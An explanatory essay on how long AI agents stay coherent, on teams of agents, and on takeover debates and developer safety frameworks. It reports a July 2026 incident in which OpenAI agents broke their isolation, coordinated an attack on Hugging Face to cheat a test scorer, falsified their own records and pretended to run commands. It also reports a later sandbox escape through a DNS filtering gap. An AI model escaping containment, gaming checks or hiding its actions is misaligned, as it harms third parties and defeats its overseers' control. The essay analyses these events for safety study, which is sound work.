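The same pattern appears in MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says agents can complete such tasks even when the work would take people weeks. More generally, METR found that agents completed projects of days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making code faster, but were much weaker when success required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries.

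### A factor, a delay or a difference in kind?

The gap between METR's time horizons and those for research delegated inside OpenAI seems to have grown from a factor of about seven in March to about 18 in October, although METR changed its tasks in between. A curve fitted to OpenAI's success rates puts the 50% horizon for delegated research at about 51 minutes in March and about two hours and 13 minutes in October. METR's figure for GPT-5.4, released in March, was 5.7 hours, and the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra was a working week.

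A delay fits the data better. METR measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and a little over two hours for GPT-5, released that August. OpenAI's delegated research was therefore about 13 months behind METR's tests in March 2026 and 14 months behind in October. If that delay held, agents would finish half of week-long research tasks by about the end of 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on two data points, and especially because researchers were changing what they delegated.

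Reliability seems to be falling further behind. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, about the level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached on METR's tasks, so the delay grew from 13 months to 20. Both horizons are extrapolated far below the two-hour tasks where OpenAI's data begin, but Naam also found that the company's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Agents that succeed often but not reliably are better suited to attacks that can be retried than to plans that have to work the first time.

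Nobody yet knows how far AI agents' judgement, stealth and ability to deal with opponents lag behind their performance on clean test tasks, and the difference may be one of kind. METR's study of agents inside AI companies in early 2026 shows how agents might manage one part of a plan but not another. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

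## Can many short-lived instances pursue a goal that none could carry alone?

A rogue deployment of the kind METR describes would be a group of agents, but most of the tests covered so far measure one agent at a time. Each instance, or running copy of a model, has a limited context window and a limited budget. If instances can divide a plan and pass it on, a group might finish work that would take a person months, even if each member can manage only an hour of it. The argument about danger would then apply to the group, and short time horizons for single agents would be less reassuring.

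### Splitting the job

Suppose the shop's database has grown to 400 tables. One instance, the coordinator, writes a list of 400 jobs and starts a fresh instance for each, giving it only the layout of one table and the rules for converting dates. Each instance copies its table, writes a short report and stops. To check the work, the coordinator can have another instance compare the old table with the new one, or give the same job to three instances and accept a result that at least two agree on. The job list, the reports and the data are in shared files, so if the coordinator fills its context window, its replacement can read them and continue.

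No instance works for more than an hour, yet the migration can take weeks. The files and the checks keep successive instances working toward the same goal, and either can fail. If the job description for the customer table leaves out the 350 people who asked for erasure, the instance copying that table cannot identify them.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

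For every move, MAKER made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each instance received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system gave to the next instance. Nothing else about the history matters in this puzzle, so no instance had to remember anything.

Several instances answered each step, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that one instance is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Then

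P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Errors by one instance | Lead required (k) | Errors after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |
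| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 97.6% |

GPT-4.1 mini made errors on the order of one in a thousand steps when it kept its answers short. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes for each move, and every move was correct. At that error rate, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per step, and a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps.

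### What voting can't fix

The table assumes that instances make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on one step of a million-step task, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a lead of three, the right answer wins that vote only 23% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run also falls to 23%, and requiring a bigger lead lowers it further.

The researchers reduced this danger by discarding answers that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because confused instances often gave such answers and tended to go wrong on the same steps. When they ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

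Voting also requires each instance to take only a few steps. An instance that makes 500 moves at 99% accuracy gets all of them right less than 1% of the time, so getting two matching correct sequences would take around 300 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each instance takes.

The hardest requirement to meet in other tasks is that someone must already know how to divide the work. The researchers supplied the strategy for this puzzle, which a short ordinary program can also solve. They chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions, and left open how many important problems can be broken up this way. A shop trying to win back its customers can't describe its situation as completely as the positions of 20 disks describe the puzzle, and there may be no single correct next move to vote on. Discussion between agents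 is not a reliable substitute. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory of why splitting and cross-checking can keep errors near zero, but the theory doesn't cover general debate between models, whose messages can be persuasive but wrong.

### Teams that write software

Programming is less tidy than the puzzle, but tests can catch many mistakes, so it is a natural place to try large teams. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. They wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, according to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin.

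In Cursor's first attempt, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another to release the file. They also avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. A later version put one lead agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging the work. That agent would stop at random, start doing the work itself, or announce that the project was finished when it wasn't.

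The final design, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, separates these jobs. A root planner holds the whole goal and writes no code. It hands parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers each do one task on their own copy of the code, know nothing about the larger system, and send back a single report that includes their doubts and any departures from the plan. The system ran for a week without human intervention and saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the busiest point.

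MAKER allowed no errors at any step, but Cursor found that requiring perfect code before every change brought the system to a halt. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady error rate and relying on other agents to make repairs. That works for a browser under construction, where a fault can be fixed a few hours later, but it would be much riskier in a plan that one visible mistake could end.

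Fortune (2026) reported Cursor's view that models now stay coherent for much longer and that a layer of software keeps hundreds of them from becoming disorganized. Lin's account gives more weight to the wording of the instructions. The agents still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

Anthropic's project had no coordinator. Nicholas Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build Linux, but it produced inefficient code and relied on an existing compiler for one stage. Claude began each session with no memory of the others and usually picked the next obvious problem. Tests, progress notes and the shared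 code kept the instances working toward the same goal.

This went well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the core of Linux, which is one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this by letting the existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could search for faults in a different part. The agents had not found this solution themselves. The projects show that large teams can work, but not how much the team added, because neither company reported what a single agent could have done with the same total budget.

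### When a team does worse than one agent

In controlled comparisons, how teams of agents perform relative to a single agent varies greatly with the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at structured financial reasoning. On planning tasks in which each step restricts the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked independently with nobody checking them amplified errors 17.2 times. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same divide in the wider literature between tasks that split easily and tasks whose parts depend closely on one another.

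Adding too many agents can also hurt performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose as the team grew, then peaked and fell. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team quadrupled the tokens used.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also explains a theoretical argument against teams. A summary can't contain more information than the text it summarises, so a single agent that sees everything should make better use of the same number of reasoning tokens than a team that passes summaries around. But this assumes that the single agent stays equally accurate as its context fills, and tests of long inputs show that agents usually don't. A team is worth using when a crowded context would do more damage than the hand-offs. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that the advantage of teams shrinks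 as individual models improve, which suggests that teams matter most for tasks just beyond what one agent can do.

A plan to gain power would include some work that divides easily among instances, such as searching thousands of computers for a weakness, and some that doesn't, such as keeping a deception consistent under questioning, where each answer limits what can be said next.

### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to work alone

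In July 2026, a large group of AI agents organised itself without being asked to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the process, the agents evaded restrictions and tampered with records of their own actions.

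Most of what outsiders know about how the agents were organised comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the highly persistent internal model mentioned earlier, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

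The agent that started the main message board had an exercise it believed was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

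The result was less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents joined whichever project looked useful. They agreed on rules for pausing work and vetoing one another's plans, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Others found that someone had changed shared work they had asked everyone to leave alone, much as Carlini's agents overwrote one another's fixes.

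### What the agents wanted

The shared aim was to cheat on a test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and reject them. The investigators told Forlini that nearly all the agents' effort went into getting past this check, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

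As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night. They had taken the idea from the same published paper, so having hundreds of them on the project did nothing to correct it. Voting has the same weakness, because instances that share a source can all make the same mistake.

Some agents risked their own exercises for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their chances of passing. Several ended their own runs this way. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Many of the volunteers thought their exercise was already lost, so they were giving up less than it seems. An agent that still hoped to pass could be more careful. The one that first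 proposed a certain kind of experiment dropped its own attempt because the risk was too high.

Few agents objected to the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that alerted anyone. If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, zero reports would suggest that fewer than one in 400 would report such a project, but they didn't, and they had no obvious way to reach a person.

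Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the runs ended at the same time, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and nobody has established why. Work on the attack fell sharply, partly because it had produced little that helped with the scorer, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Could one agent have done it?

The investigators think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. The clearest cases involved experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them, since only other agents could learn from the results.

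By 13 July the group had still not found a general way past the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it was a distraction. They relied on AI agents to analyse the enormous record, and warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

Even on a cautious reading, the incident makes the limits of single agents less reassuring. The argument's third premise is that a system that loses track of what it is doing won't finish a long plan. In July, instances crashed, ran out of budget or gave up their runs, and others continued from their notes. The messages mostly had to report progress, since the goal hardly needed passing on when the agents came from nearly the same model and many had the same kind of impossible exercise.

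The agents wanted to cheat a test, a much weaker motive than the desire for lasting power that the argument requires. The investigation gives no evidence that they planned to use their access for anything after the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 had a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Seeking resources in this way is what instrumental convergence would predict, though on a small scale and for a limited purpose.

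The agents that worked for results they would never see are harder to interpret. They may have cared about what happened after their own runs, which would be a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense, or they may only have learned to help whoever asks. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. An agent with that habit may give up its run without having any aim for the future, though the harm to the people attacked was much the same either way.

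### Drexler's bounded services

An earlier view is that dividing work among AI systems can make them safer. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, while people decide what to combine them for. He thought people could prevent collusion by using different kinds of systems and restricting each system's information and communication.

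Meyerson and colleagues make a related argument for MAKER. They argue that an instance that is given only one small step is easier to confine and audit, that small models can do most of the work, and that instances that run separately have less opportunity to collude. Their experiment supports part of Drexler's case by showing that a very long task doesn't require any component to have a long horizon.

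But limiting what the workers know does not limit the goal of whoever directs them. An instance told to delete 350 customer records can't tell whether those customers asked for it or a coordinator has its own reason for removing them. A worker that would refuse to help with a harmful plan might carry out every step of it if it saw only one at a time. Cursor's workers, which know nothing about the larger system, are in this position.

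OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be bounded, each with one exercise, a finite budget and its own sandbox. They didn't meet Drexler's other conditions, since nearly all were copies of one model and they could communicate after all. The incident therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows that intended boundaries are not enough, because capable agents may build the missing connections themselves.

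### Measuring the coherence of a group

Hägele and colleagues' split between bias and variance helps explain why a group can be more coherent than its members. Voting reduces the variance between instances but leaves the bias they share. Suppose each copy of the migration agent prefers to delete awkward records 60% of the time. If an option needs a lead of ten votes to win, the group will choose deletion 98% of the time, so an unreliable tendency becomes a nearly fixed policy. If each copy has only a 12% tendency to do something harmful, requiring a lead of three cuts that to about 0.25%. Voting can therefore suppress a bad tendency or entrench it, depending on whether most instances would vote for it.

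Tests of single agents would miss this. A developer might find that no instance keeps to a harmful aim for more than an hour and conclude that the model is too erratic to be dangerous, even though a few hundred instances with a shared file could keep to it for a week. Group tests could measure what share of the combined work serves one aim, whether new instances adopt it, and how much of the project continues when testers remove the coordinator. Menon and colleagues ran a two-model version of such a test, in which one model took over a run after another had strayed from the task.

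The July incident offers rough early evidence on this question. The group survived its founder's hand-over, but the attack faded within hours of losing its main coordinators. Some of the group's habits lasted longer. For example, agents that found the message board after 13 July adopted the message-signing system that earlier agents had developed to stop impersonation.

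## Would gradual arrival leave time to correct mistakes?

Hugging Face shut out the last of the attacking agents on 13 July 2026, and OpenAI could then study what they had done and change how it contains its models. People who hope that coherence will arrive gradually are counting on this sequence, in which an agent misbehaves without doing irreversible damage and its developers can fix the problem before a more capable model arrives. Developers would not get this practice if agents suddenly gained the ability to carry out long harmful plans. They would get it if the ability came gradually, but it would help only if they learned from it faster than the agents improved.

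### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that practice on weaker systems will be enough. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure at that level would kill everyone and leave no second try. One of his examples of a dangerous system is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. He thinks the problem is solvable, and expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

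Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach us a lot, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones. A shop can rehearse a database migration on a copy because the copy behaves like the original. But no rehearsal gives an AI a real chance to get rid of its programmers, and he thinks some problems may appear only when an AI has that chance. Developers could try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory, but he argues that this helps only if they foresee the important ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work at dangerous levels of capability.

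In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares gives a reason to expect an abrupt change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He predicts that some team's AI will start to work well far outside its training, in fields like bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour won't carry over with its skills. Many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so training tends to make a system competent whatever its goals are. There is no comparable pressure for its goals to match ours. In his example, a fictional company easily trains its systems to accept shutdown in video games, but after the turn they no longer accept it, though they keep their skills.

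Soares admits that he expects little new evidence before the sharp left turn, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes. Agents that work unsupervised for days are closer to the case that worries Soares.

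In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, that an AI takeover could be an abrupt coup, and that there may be no "fire alarm" beforehand. But he expects researchers to learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training works against a system that hides its abilities, and slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability should appear first. He also thinks that researchers can study deception in weak models, and that AI will be speeding up alignment research by the time it greatly speeds up AI research in general.

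Christiano worries more about how institutions will respond. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they develop AI further.

The record so far favours Christiano's view on the pace of change, since even the largest apparent jump in task length put its developer only about four months ahead of trend. That doesn't refute Soares, whose main claim is about whether good behaviour survives when an AI gains new abilities.

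### How smooth growth can cross a line quickly

Consider a harmful plan that would take a skilled person one month, or 167 working hours. In the half-life model, each doubling of an agent's 50% horizon changes its chance of completing the plan to the square root of what it was before. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the chance grows like this:

| Months since 1% | 50% horizon | Chance of completing the plan |
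|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 h | 1% |
| 3.6 | 50 h | 10% |
| 7.2 | 101 h | 32% |
| 10.8 | 201 h | 56% |
| 14.4 | 402 h | 75% |
| 18 | 804 h | 87% |

The rise from 1% to 50% takes about ten months, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about sixteen. The horizon would follow a straight line on METR's chart throughout. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly what The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra, would have a 5% to 6% chance.

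Ten months is a short time in the AI industry. Anthropic released at least five major models between February and November 2026. At that pace, developers would have about two months to find, understand and fix each model's failures before the next release.

The crossing takes longer if success falls off more slowly with task length, as METR's measurements suggest:

| Success curve | 1% to 50% | 10% to 90% |
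|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (half-life model) | 10 months | 16 months |
| Failure rate that falls during a task (k = 0.6) | 16 months | 27 months |
| METR's curve with its typical slope | 28 months | 26 months |

A flatter curve also makes the crossing start earlier. On METR's typical curve, an agent has a 1% chance of completing the month-long plan when its horizon is 50 minutes, a level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed by February 2025. This lengthens the warning period, but much of it falls when nobody is looking for a month-long plan.

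AI progress on messy work may follow a different trend. In October, agents doing delegated research at OpenAI lagged METR's test results by about 14 months, and the length of task they could complete 80% of the time had hardly grown since March. A plan that depends on judgement and secrecy could therefore become feasible more gradually, and a year or more later, than METR's results suggest.

A plan can succeed well before the average attempt has a 50% chance of success. Suppose agents make ten independent attempts a month, starting when each has a 1% chance, and keep trying after failures. Under the half-life model, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the first 30 attempts succeeds. Those attempts take three months, and the chance per attempt stays below 5% throughout. Christiano could point out that people would probably see dozens of failures first. Yudkowsky could reply that those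 failures help only if people recognise them and find a fix that also stops the attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Was July the last clear warning?

In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said she personally felt that it was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted their own runs, and some were learning to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied showed an agent pretending to run one command while running another.

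Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring, then gradually gain control as the company handed more of its work to AI. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people. Future groups might hide better, and companies might play down what they find, so Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear.

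Readers questioned how a takeover could happen within six months, since most of the routes they could think of, such as advanced nanotechnology or a robot coup, seemed unavailable that soon. After Cotra explained her reasoning in more detail, one reader took the six-month forecast to cover only the first step, the hidden deployment. The later steps depend on people continuing to supply computing power and rely on compromised systems, which gives them several chances to stop the takeover. Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents trying very hard to complete their task.

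The weakest part of Cotra's reading is the word "halfway", which treats scale, cooperation and deceit as a distance when nobody knows whether one more step of the same size would be enough. In a study from early 2026, METR had concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. The evidence is also limited because one of the AI agents that helped the investigators read the records had itself taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators don't believe it deceived them but can't confirm this.

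OpenAI has said that its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. Weaker failures did come first, as Christiano predicted, but the signs in May did not prevent the much larger failure in July. In September, OpenAI disclosed later, smaller incidents, which can't show whether anyone would notice a well-hidden attempt.

### What developers did next

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its best models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

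The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When an alert is in the most serious category, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September, ten weeks after the July attack, an agent in training was still able to get past OpenAI's containment. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught the breach, raising an alert within 15 minutes that reached reviewers three minutes later.

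OpenAI stopped that run and on 25 September announced a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

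Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The company found a problem in testing and held the model back, which is how gradual arrival should work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

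The two training pauses lasted about 20 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped during them, they would have lengthened a ten-month transition by less than a month. Their value depends on what OpenAI fixed in that time, and better containment may not be enough. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The September escape supports her view, since the training already penalised such behaviour and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the old one.

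A pause would not gain much time unless other companies also slowed down. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, and President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

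### Does a sharp line suit a gradual ability?

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to act when a model reaches certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. The capability thresholds are most precise for abilities such as hacking and much vaguer for long-range autonomy.

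OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. But it lists this only as a "research category", with no threshold, because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand the threat well enough. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change.

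Under the framework, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High in one of the three main areas. One argument it may use is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That argument gets weaker with every doubling of the time horizon, but no particular doubling triggers a review.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, comes closer to a scale. It has three tiers for loss of control:

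- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks of several steps but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted.
- **Tier 2:** it roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection.
- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

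OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. The tiers don't specify a task length or success rate, and each combines persistence with stealth, although a model may gain one long before the other. They also describe a single model, so they could fail to cover a group of agents that together sustain a plan none of them could complete alone.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. Later versions focus on whether a model understands its situation and can get around oversight well enough to undermine human control. These abilities are more relevant to a takeover, but harder to measure than task length.

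Even a precise threshold for task length would be hard to apply. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon covered about 13 months of progress, longer than the ten months an agent needs to go from a 1% to a 50% success rate under the half-life model. A developer could act as soon as the top of the interval reached the threshold. For Opus 4.6, the top was 5.5 times the central estimate, so the developer would act about nine months sooner than if it used the central estimate. Acting that early would put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't follow the same rule.

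OpenAI has already used a rule like this for hacking. In August, it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

One advantage of a sharp line is that a company commits to it before knowing which model will cross it. Without one, managers can always decide that the newest model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. A company could avoid choosing a single line by requiring evidence of safety for each new model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a similar proposal, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

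OpenAI has since proposed a series of thresholds that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. That suits an ability that arrives gradually, because early failures can serve as warnings only while people can still see them. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
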